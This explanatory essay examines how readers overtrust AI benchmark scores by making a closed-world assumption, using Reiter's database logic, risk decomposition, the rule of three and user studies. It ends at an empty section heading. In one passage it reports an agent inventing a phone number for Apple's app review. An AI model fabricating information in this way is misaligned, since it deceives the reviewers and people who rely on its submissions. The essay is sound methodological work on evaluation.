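# Closed-world assumptions in AI evaluation and overtrust in benchmark results

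## What it means to treat a test as a closed world

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and people who buy, regulate or fund AI read the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Some of these readers make a closed-world assumption by inferring that whatever the test did not contain is false, absent or irrelevant. If the system failed none of the test's tasks, they conclude that it will not fail in use. The term comes from 1970s database logic, where the inference is often correct. In AI evaluation, it can lead to overtrust, which means relying on a result more than the evidence supports.

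### The parts of a benchmark, and what a score is

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the usual names for the parts of an evaluation. A task consists of a problem for the system to solve and a statement of what counts as solving it. One attempt at it is called a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader scores each trial and may be a program that checks the result, a second language model with a rubric, or a human judge. The harness is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. Part of that software turns the model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps, so evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and that part of the software together.

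A test score measures how well a result matches criteria written beforehand. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, may tell the customer that it has booked the seat, but it is graded on whether the reservation exists in the test's database. In τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model plays the customer, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, this was the better solution for the customer, but it failed under the criteria as written.

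An agent's score also depends on how the evaluator combines the trials. If trials are independent, an agent that succeeds in 75% of them will pass all three of three trials only about 42% of the time (0.75³), but will pass at least one of the three about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

A plain average score can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions actually in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different choice of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in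 generalized accuracy.

Deployment is the use of a system on real cases, by real users, with real consequences. Generalized accuracy does not measure performance in deployment, since it concerns only more questions of the same kind. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, releasing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where to find certain credentials. It also invented a phone number for the review. Of roughly $1,000 in costs, $25 went on developing the app, the part that a test of isolated coding skill would have covered, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether the review had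 finished. This was one run with one simple app, and cost is a poor measure of difficulty, but a coding test gives an agent no occasion for behaviour like inventing the phone number.

### Reiter's closed-world assumption

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, wanted to know how a program should answer a question when its database has no relevant entry. His example in *On Reasoning by Default* is an airline timetable. Someone looks for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none listed, and concludes that there is none. The timetable lists only the flights that exist, because far more pairs of cities lack a direct flight than have one, and readers infer that unlisted flights don't exist.

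Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, put the rule in exact form. It works on a database DB and on simple statements, or atoms, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". For every atom that DB does not prove, the rule adds the negation:

EDB = { not-P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

The program then answers questions from DB and EDB together. Suppose *a* and *b* are two flights, P means "serves meals" and Q means "runs daily". The record contains P(a), Q(a) and Q(b). Of the four possible atoms, only P(b) is missing, and nothing in the record proves it, so the rule adds not-P(b), which means flight *b* serves no meals.

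The same rule breaks down on a database that holds only "A or B". A clerk might know that a plane left for Boston or Denver without knowing which. The database proves neither A nor B, so the rule adds both not-A and not-B, which together contradict "A or B". Reiter showed that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under the rule. Every clause in a Horn database has at most one atom without a "not" in front of it, so the database cannot state an open choice like the clerk's.

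Conclusions can be consistent and still be false, though. The closed-world assumption is sound only when the record is complete. In Reiter's words, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". His counterexample is a timetable compiled by people who do not know whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. They leave the flight out, and the reader concludes that it does not exist. This conclusion may be wrong even though the database is consistent.

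Under the open-world assumption, anything missing from the record is unknown. Reiter illustrates the drawback with four teachers, *a* to *d*, and a table of who teaches whom. The table lists *a* and *b* as teaching student B, but has no such entry for *c* or *d*. The closed-world answer to the question of who does not teach B is *c* and *d*, while the open-world answer is an empty list, because nothing in the table proves that any teacher does not teach B. To get a useful answer under the open-world assumption, someone would have to enter every negative fact by hand.

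The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that applies the closed-world rule only to the parts of a record that somebody has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a record showing that a piece of software passed its unit tests, with no entry about approval for release. Its approval is unknown under the open-world rule, and it has no approval under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, the answer is "no approval" if the list of approvals has been declared complete and "unknown" otherwise. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the language models tested on such questions, answered 93.6% correctly overall, but it was right under all three rules in only 77.4% of the scenarios where the rule changes the answer. It mostly erred by being too cautious, answering "unknown" where the prompt had declared the record complete.

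### From missing flights to missing failures

A list of observed failures can be read in the same way as the timetable, with "the system fails on case *x*" as the atom. A reader who finds no failure listed for case *x* concludes that the system handles it, treating "the test found no failure" as if it meant "there is no failure".

Suppose an airline's agent passes all fifty refund tasks in a benchmark, with a simulated customer who writes clear English. If the evaluators ran every task and graded it properly, their record of those tasks is complete, and the local closed-world rule lets us conclude that the agent failed none of them in those runs. The record doesn't cover a customer who changes her mind halfway through or pastes in the wrong booking number, so the open-world assumption applies to those cases, and whether the agent would handle them is unknown.

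Readers who trust a test too much can also underestimate a system, concluding that it cannot do a task because the test recorded no success. Kapoor and colleagues note that a capable agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a rate limit or an unreliable on-screen button.

A blank in a test report can mean several things. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes that evaluators report "not evaluated", "evaluated with no signal" and "operationally safe" separately. In its case study, 17 of 72 combinations of operating regime and component failed the check on their reference data, so the evaluation left them out. Anyone who counted only alarms would have mistaken those 17 for combinations without problems.

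Reiter's contradiction can also arise in testing. Suppose orders keep disappearing and the engineers know that either the search tool or the payment tool is causing it, but their test suite finds no fault in either. If they conclude from this that neither tool is faulty, they contradict what they already know.

Applying Reiter's term to benchmarks is an analogy, and it is loose in places. His rule operates on statements that a program can or cannot prove, whereas a score is a rate from a sample. Absence of failure in a sample can be real evidence: no failures in 300 independent cases, drawn from the same mix as deployment and run under the same conditions, would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That proviso does the work that completeness does for the timetable. Airlines also publish timetables with the intention that people read them as complete, and database programmers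 write the rule into their code. Readers of benchmarks usually make the inference without stating it, so one has to reconstruct it from what they go on to claim or do. (The historian Paul Edwards uses "closed world" differently, for a Cold War vision of the globe as one system under computerised surveillance and control.)

### What a test's authors can and cannot foresee

Omissions from a test differ in kind, and a scheme by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich helps to sort them. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, distinguishes these regions:

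- The possible universe is the presumably unbounded space of everything that could turn up.
- The known universe is the part that the designer knows about.
- The modelled universe is the part that the system has the means to represent.
- The task is the space of problems that the system must deal with to do its job.

In a narrow AI system, the modelled universe is the same as the task. For example, designers fix a list of diseases and symptoms and optimise a program to choose among them. Dietterich calls this closed-world design and sees novelty as its difficulty. A chest X-ray might show COVID before anyone had listed the disease, or an automated car might encounter a one-wheeled electric board. Recognising such unknown classes is a research problem of its own. For large language models, Dietterich drew the modelled universe as nearly identical to the known universe, but warned that what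 the models have learned may be unreliable. The possible universe still extends beyond both.

Dietterich was describing systems, but his regions also fit tests. Benchmark designers can write tasks only about situations they know of, and cost limits them to a few of those. They can publish the score with a list of cases they knowingly left out, such as the customer with the wrong booking number, but that list can't include cases nobody thought of. A better model doesn't remove this limit and may make the problem worse, because it may find courses of action the designers never considered, as Opus 4.5 did with the airline's policy.

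### A closed test is a design, a closed-world assumption is an inference

A test is closed when its designers fix the tasks, conditions and environment in advance. This allows different laboratories to repeat a measurement and compare models on equal terms. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues admit that their long, realistic evaluations are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models cleanly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, also notes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

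People make the closed-world assumption after a test has been run, when they interpret the result. "The agent passed 45 of 50 refund tasks with this harness" only reports what happened, but someone who concludes from it that "the agent can handle our refunds" is making the assumption, unless they have other evidence about cases outside the fifty. Running the test well does not show that this conclusion is justified. The NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document, which gives international guidance on automated evaluations, does not cover how to interpret results. Readers can also draw too broad a conclusion from an open test. One published app does not establish that agents can reliably publish apps, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt.

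Whether the tasks measure the ability they are meant to measure is a separate question, that of construct validity. A closed test restricts three things, and each restriction matters only where deployment departs from it:

- **Variables.** The test holds at one value conditions that vary in use, such as the user, the prompt or the budget; an airline that runs its agent on the benchmark's own harness loses nothing by that particular restriction.
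- **Distribution.** The test contains one mix of cases and deployment may bring another, which is why *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the users, environments and conditions behind a measurement as part of the claim.
- **Environment.** The system acts in a constructed setting, such as a copy of a booking database, without the live services and other people that its actions would affect in use.

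## From a benchmark score to a claim about deployment

An airline whose customer-service agent scores 96% on a benchmark will probably expect the agent to handle about 96% of real requests. This inference has the form "it scored *s*, so it will perform at about *s* in use", and part of it is already in the usual definition of a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, defines a benchmark as test datasets and metrics "conceptualised as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". Anyone with access can check what the datasets and metrics contain, but whether they represent the task depends on five premises.

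### The five premises

A reader who expects the airline's agent to do as well with customers as it did in the test relies on all of these:

1. The items are a fair sample. The benchmark's tasks give about the same result as the wider set of tasks that its designers took them from, or could have written.
2. Deployment cases come from the same distribution. Customers ask for the same kinds of thing as the test's tasks, in the same proportions.
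3. The held-fixed variables do not matter or sit at typical values. Examples are the customer's patience and the number of steps the agent may take.
4. The environment behaves alike. The live booking system responds to the agent's actions as the test's copy did.
5. The metric captures what matters. The grader passes the work that the airline and its customers would count as a success, and fails the rest.

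If any of these premises fails, the score can be too high or too low. When Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, a flaw in the metric made the score understate what the agent had done for the customer.

The word "typical" makes the third premise weaker than it sounds. Suppose the agent always succeeds with the nine customers in ten who give their booking number and always fails with the rest. A test with a typical customer, who gives the number, would produce a score of 100%, but the success rate in use would be 90%. The airline needs to know the agent's average performance across all its customers, which may differ from its performance with a typical one.

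### Test risk and deployment risk

Statisticians would write the two failure rates as expected losses, or risks. Let x be a case, such as a refund request, let v be the conditions the test holds fixed, and let e be the environment. The scored loss ℓ(x, v, e) is 1 if the grader fails the agent's work and 0 if the grader passes it. The real loss L(x, v, e), which lies between 0 and 1, is the one the airline and its customers care about.

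Test cases come from a distribution Q, with conditions v₀ and environment e₀. Real cases come from a distribution P. It covers the conditions as well as the cases, because impatient customers may also be the ones with complicated requests. The live environment is e₁. Then:

R_test = E[ℓ(x, v₀, e₀)], with x from Q

R_use = E[L(x, v, e₁)], with x and v from P

The expectations also run over the agent's own variation from one attempt to the next. A benchmark run yields neither quantity. It yields r = 1 − s, the share of the n tasks that the agent failed. The premises connect r to R_use by changing one thing at a time:

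| Quantity | Premise that equates it with the row above |
|---|---|
| r, the observed failure rate | (starting point) |
| E[ℓ(x, v₀, e₀)], x from Q: the test risk | The items are a fair sample |
| E[ℓ(x, v₀, e₀)], x from P | Deployment cases come from the same distribution |
| E[ℓ(x, v, e₀)], x and v from P | Held-fixed variables do not matter or sit at typical values |
| E[ℓ(x, v, e₁)], x and v from P | The environment behaves alike |
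| E[L(x, v, e₁)], x and v from P: the deployment risk | The metric captures what matters |

The total error, R_use − r, is the sum of the five differences between neighbouring rows. These differences can cancel. For example, real requests might raise the failure rate by five points, while the live booking system lowers it by five because it tolerates more errors than the test's copy. The score would then correctly predict the failure rate in deployment until the airline changed either the requests or the booking system.

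The order of the rows is a choice, and where conditions interact, a different order would divide the gap differently among the premises. For example, a vague request may do no harm when the agent has fifty steps to work out what was meant, but ruin the task when it has five. The failure could then be attributed to either the request or the step limit. The size of the whole gap is therefore a meaningful quantity, but the share due to any one premise may have no unique value.

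### What the usual error bar covers

Suppose a system passes 960 of 1,000 tasks. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000), or about 0.62 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either side of 96%. This interval reflects how much the score would vary if evaluators drew another 1,000 tasks from Q, so it covers only the premise that the items are a fair sample.

Now suppose that 15% of real requests are of a kind that the benchmark never included, and that the other 85% go exactly as tested. If the agent succeeds on a share q of the untested kind, then

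success in use = 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, success in use can be anything from 81.6% to 96.6%. The airline, which has to staff a desk for the failures, could see anywhere from 3.4% to 18.4% of requests fail. Running 100,000 tasks of the kind already tested would shrink the sampling error to about 0.12 points, but the 15-point range would remain.

The extremes are unlikely. An agent that handles most refunds will rarely fail at every request of some new kind. Someone with good reason to think that it succeeds on at least half of such requests could narrow the range to between 89.1% and 96.6%, but that reason has to come from outside the benchmark. A reader who expects "about 96%" is making the closed-world assumption by setting q at 96% without having observed any requests of the untested kind.

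Cases that the benchmark includes in the wrong proportions are much easier to correct for. If the agent passes 99% of simple refunds and 84% of group bookings, and the benchmark mixes them four to one, the score is 96%. If the airline's real requests split evenly, reweighting the two pass rates gives 91.5%. But this requires the results for individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding those results after computing the total.

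Sampling error itself depends on which of NIST's two accuracies the evaluator wants to estimate: benchmark accuracy, on the fixed items, or generalized accuracy, on all similar ones. If the items vary in difficulty and the evaluator runs each of n items m times, the variance of the average score is roughly

B/n + W/(n × m)

where B is the variance between items in the chance of success, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. For benchmark accuracy the items are given, so the term B/n drops out.

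With one attempt per task, the 960 passes in the example could have come from either of two quite different agents, and we could not tell which. One passes 960 particular tasks every time and fails the other 40 every time. A second run would give 960 again, so its benchmark accuracy has no error, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 1.2 points. The other agent has a 96% chance of passing each task. Both of its accuracies are uncertain by 1.2 points, and running each task ten times would cut that to about 0.4.

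The difference appears in real data. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models' results varied more between questions, but less between attempts at the same question, than they did on judging whether arguments were logically valid. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind NIST's February announcement, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging did, but required further assumptions about the data.

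In the notation above, generalized accuracy is 1 − R_test, with Q as the population of similar items, so it does not include P, e₁ or L. Even Q may be hard to define. Few designers draw items at random from a list rather than writing or picking them, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* counts underspecified item selection among the main faults of current evaluations. The error bar then refers to a population that nobody can describe. Many authors omit error bars altogether. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

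### When a test finds no failures

The usual formula doesn't work for a perfect score (s = 100%) because it gives a standard error of zero, as if completing fifty refund tasks without a failure proved that the agent never fails. A better method is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of completing all fifty without a failure.

Let the true failure rate be p and the trials independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

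(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 clean cases. With the fifty refund tasks the bound is 5.8%, so the airline's perfect score is compatible with about one failure in every seventeen requests of the same kind. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it, for n above 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which was written for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

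The bound holds only for the distribution the trials came from. Three hundred runs without a failure, all with a patient simulated customer, bound the failure rate for that kind of customer, but the rate for angry customers may differ. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 tasks are really 30 templates with ten variations each, and the variations pass or fail together, then n is effectively 30 and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

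A bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds, which analysts adopt to be conservative, can backfire when used in later predictions and decisions. It recommends combining the clean trials with other knowledge about the failure rate and using the full resulting probability distribution in those later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and engineers test each step 300 times without a failure. Adding ten bounds of 1% gives about 10% for the whole procedure. If the steps fail independently, though, the 3,000 clean trials together put the bound for the whole procedure near 1%, because ten steps that each failed 1% of the time would almost never get through all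 those trials without a failure.

For rare and serious failures the rule demands a great many trials. An error that may occur at most once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 clean ones. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the equivalent for self-driving cars at RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to cover

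n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

A record without any deaths is the most favourable case. Once deaths occur, the analyst has to estimate how often they happen, and estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion. A very safe car is harder to verify than a poor one because it produces so few failures to count. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths,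 so testing for them takes much less driving. A record of 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would show that the cars match human drivers on those measures.

A larger fleet would solve part of the problem. The fleet in this calculation was large for 2016, but 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. However, the calculation treats every mile as a draw from one distribution, so 275 million miles on dry suburban roads would put an upper bound on the death rate only for those roads. Kalra and Paddock name bad weather and complex surroundings as conditions in which self-driving cars might do worse than people. Developers also tested almost always with a trained operator ready to take over, a condition held fixed in testing that would change in deployment if the finished car has no operator. And a software update changes the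 system, so the earlier miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it drives like the old one.

### Estimating the share of cases nobody has seen

The earlier example assumed that 15% of requests were untested. An airline that logs real requests can estimate part of that share, including requests that nobody anticipated.

Suppose a log of 1,000 requests contains 40 types of request that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next request will be of a type not in the log is 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because if any given request in the log had arrived last, its type would have been new only if no other logged request shared it, which is true of 40 of the 1,000.

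In symbols, let type i have probability pᵢ. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in N requests is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

which is the expected total probability of the types still unseen after N − 1 requests. Nobody has to list the missing types or know how many there are.

The estimate can replace the guess in the earlier calculation. If the benchmark covers every type in the log in the right proportions, the agent passes 96% of it, and 4% of tasks in use are of unseen types, then the agent's success rate in use would be between 92.2% and 96.2%, ignoring sampling error and assuming the other premises hold.

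The estimate also makes a closed-world assumption. The imagined swap works only if any of the requests could equally well have come last, so the source of requests must stay the same. A storm that grounds 200 flights, or a new rule on fares, brings in new types at a rate that the airline cannot estimate from last month's log. The result depends, too, on how finely the airline sorts requests. The estimate is close to 100% if every differently worded request counts as a separate type, and close to zero if the airline uses a handful of broad headings. The sorting has to follow differences that could change whether the agent succeeds, and people may not know those differences in advance. Finally, the calculation needs requests from deployment, because counting rare types among a benchmark's own items only measures the variety its designers put into it.

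### Construct, external and ecological validity

Psychologists ran into the same premises long before anyone tested language models, and their terms for them have passed into AI evaluation.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. It concerns both the premise about the metric and the choice of items, since a "reasoning" test made up of arithmetic may measure only arithmetic. It matters most when the claim about deployment names the ability the test is meant to measure. An airline that cares about refunds can judge a refund test directly, but one that buys an agent for its "reasoning" has to ask what the reasoning score reflects.

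In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked 56 benchmarks this way by running 53 models on them. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is said to measure, such as knowledge, refusal or bias. If the labels are right, two bias benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less.

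Model rankings often correlated only weakly among safety benchmarks with the same label. Among capability benchmarks, they often correlated as strongly across labels as within them. In some cases, rankings were more similar between benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, than between benchmarks that shared a concept. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks, so a buyer who picks a model for its good BBQ-accuracy may just be picking one that reasons well. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new model.

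These correlations raise doubts but do little to settle them. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, or because they define bias in different and equally defensible ways. The strong correlations among capability benchmarks could mean that one general ability explains most of the scores. A high score on one benchmark would then be fair evidence of high scores on others, and the only mistake would be to label the benchmarks as measures of separate abilities. The study left out multi-turn tasks, so it offers no direct evidence about benchmarks for agents.

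External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases, people and settings outside the test. It covers the premises about the distribution, the held-fixed variables and the environment. Ecological validity is narrower. It concerns how closely the test's conditions and setting resemble those of everyday life, so it covers the held-fixed variables and the environment but not whether the designers sampled enough tasks. The psychologist Ulric Neisser championed it in 1978, when he complained that laboratory research on memory had neglected the questions that mattered in practice.

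A test can look realistic and still mislead. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that whether a result carries over depends more on the meaning people give to the situation and their own actions in it than on surface resemblance to daily life. The article treats whether a result carries over as an empirical question. For benchmarks, this implies that a perfect visual copy of the airline's booking page may be less useful than a crude one that returns the same errors as the real page.

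Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel show formally that generalising a causal finding requires assumptions about construct validity, external validity and internal validity (that the study correctly identified the cause in the setting it examined) together. A benchmark score is not usually a causal finding, but generalising from one also requires several assumptions together, because R_use − r is the sum of five differences. Enlarging the test sample reduces only one of them.

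### Results that need not generalise

Researchers who run artificial tests don't always want to predict a real-world rate. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *American Psychologist* that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when the experimenters never intended to generalise. Experimenters may instead be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Mook also argued that when researchers do generalise, the artificial setting sometimes strengthens their case.

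According to W. W. Norton's teaching text *The Criteria of Sound Research*, whether a study needs to resemble real life depends on its purpose. A study of whether television violence makes children more aggressive should use programmes that resemble real ones. Few people will ever be ordered by an authority to hurt someone, as the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments were, but the experiments still help explain why such things happen.

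Mook's argument supports several uses of benchmarks, most clearly showing that a system can do something. If a model breaks into a test server once in fifty attempts, that establishes the ability under those conditions, and we don't need to know how often real servers resemble the test server. The metric premise still applies, because the success must be genuine and not depend on, say, a password left in the instructions. Similarly, a single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a system never fails.

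Researchers can also use a benchmark to test an explanation. For example, if a model has learned a general method for multiplication, it should be able to multiply twelve-digit numbers. A sharp drop in accuracy on those numbers would be evidence against that explanation, even though hardly any user will ever type them.

Artificial test conditions strengthen a claim about deployment when they are known to be easier or harder than real ones. An agent that fails refund tasks with a cooperative customer, clear instructions and no time limit is very unlikely to do better with an uncooperative customer, unclear instructions and a deadline. Likewise, an agent that succeeds under conditions harsher than any in deployment should also succeed in deployment. Both inferences require the test to be easier, or harder, in every respect that matters, but a test is often easier in one way and harder in another.

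Comparisons between models are only partly protected when a benchmark's premises about deployment fail. A developer who runs last week's version and this week's on the same tasks can learn that an update caused new failures on those tasks, without assuming anything about customers. The claim that model A will beat model B in deployment does require an assumption about them. It is enough that the premises fail to the same extent for both models, because subtracting one failure rate from the other removes the errors that affect both equally. But one model may have been tuned to the benchmark's format, or may cope better with an angry customer, and then the ranking can reverse.

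An airline that wants to know what share of next month's requests its agent will handle needs a rate, which Mook's defence does not cover. Mitchell (2012) notes that researchers often answer doubts about external validity as Mook did, by saying that artificial studies advance theories that explain behaviour elsewhere. Others check whether the relation they found in the laboratory also holds in the field. For the airline, the equivalent of a field study would be a trial on a random sample of its own requests, with its own customers and booking system, and with outcomes judged by what happened to the customers.

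## Conditions a benchmark holds constant: users, harnesses, graders and budgets

An airline that tests its agent only with patient customers cannot learn from the results how much patience matters. To estimate how a condition v affects success y, a statistician needs cases in which v differs. The standard formula for the effect is

slope = Cov(v, y) / Var(v)

Here Cov(v, y) measures how much success and v vary together, and Var(v) measures how much v varies. If every simulated customer is equally patient, both are zero and the slope is 0/0, which is undefined, so the data cannot show whether patience affects success.

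Suppose one agent passes 96% of refund tasks with any customer, while another passes 96% with patient customers but only 70% with impatient ones. If the airline's test includes only patient customers, both agents score 96%, and a longer test with the same kind of customer would not separate them. Anyone who concludes that they will do equally well in use is making the closed-world assumption.

To check the premise about held-fixed variables, somebody has to vary the condition and see whether the result moves. Researchers have done this with users, harnesses, graders and budgets. (A grader that never changes is a fixed condition like the others, although its mistakes also break the premise about the metric.)

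### Patients who consult a chatbot

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that the biggest weakness of benchmarks may be that they leave out how people use AI and act on what it tells them. For example, a medical benchmark gives the model a complete and clearly written case, but someone who falls ill at home has to decide what to tell the model and what to make of its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 UK adults.

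Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group produced 600 responses.

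When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

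The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and about a third of which were correct. In roughly half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition.

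Two tests without human participants would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a scenario correctly, while participants using that model scored below 20% on the scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did. This is a reason to doubt the simulated customers in benchmarks like τ²-Bench, although a medical study can't show how well they imitate an airline's real customers.

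Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now two years old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would do better. The 2024 models could already name a relevant condition almost every time when given the full case, so more medical knowledge would not fix much of the drop in performance when people used them, but asking users better questions might. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs either more or less carefully.

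### The wording of a question

Most benchmarks use one wording for each question, but users with the same problem will describe it in many ways. In the medical study, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In two other conversations, the model centred its answer on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

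Bean and colleagues present the haemorrhage case as an extreme one. It doesn't prove that the wording made the difference, because a model's answers also vary from run to run. To separate the two causes, an evaluator would have to send each message many times and compare how much the answers vary between messages with how much they vary for the same message.

A benchmark with one wording per question cannot compare a model's answers across different wordings. Suppose a model gives the right advice for 19 of 20 ways of describing a symptom. It will fail the question every time if the designers chose the one it gets wrong, and pass otherwise. Over hundreds of questions, this luck averages out if the designers word questions as users do. If they write more clearly than users, the score will be too high however many questions they add.

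### Novices in a biology laboratory

A later trial tested newer models in biology. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and researchers and governments worry that the models could help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several from OpenAI, including GPT-5 from August. All of them ran with their safety classifiers off.

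Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models may still have helped in this trial, so taking "no significant difference" to mean that they were no help would be another closed-world mistake. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some secondary results pointed towards a benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without (P = 0.059). An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, put the success rate with models at about 1.4 times the rate without, with a 95%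 interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

The trial is weaker evidence about users than the medical study because it had no arm in which the models did the work alone, and it changed the task as well as the user, from answering written questions to handling cells and equipment. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to watch than to read. The models themselves also made mistakes, often recommending wrong DNA sequences. The trial does show that a model's high score on a biology benchmark does not measure a novice's chance of success. It gives no estimate for 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to measure the worst case.

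### One model, two harnesses

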